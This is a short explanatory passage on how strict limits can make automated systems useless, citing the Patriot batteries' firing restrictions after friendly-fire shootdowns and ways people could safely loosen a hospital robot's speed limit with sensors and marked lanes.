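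A strict enough limit makes a machine useless. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot hit another friendly aircraft in that war. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley thought the order had taken Patriot out of the fight. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

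People can sometimes loosen a limit safely by finding out more or by changing the surroundings. A sensor that measures how slippery the floor is would let the hospital's robot drive faster on dry days. Detectors on the doors could warn it that someone is coming out. A marked lane 2 metres from the doorways would let it drive at 2 metres per second on a dry floor, as long as people kept out of it.
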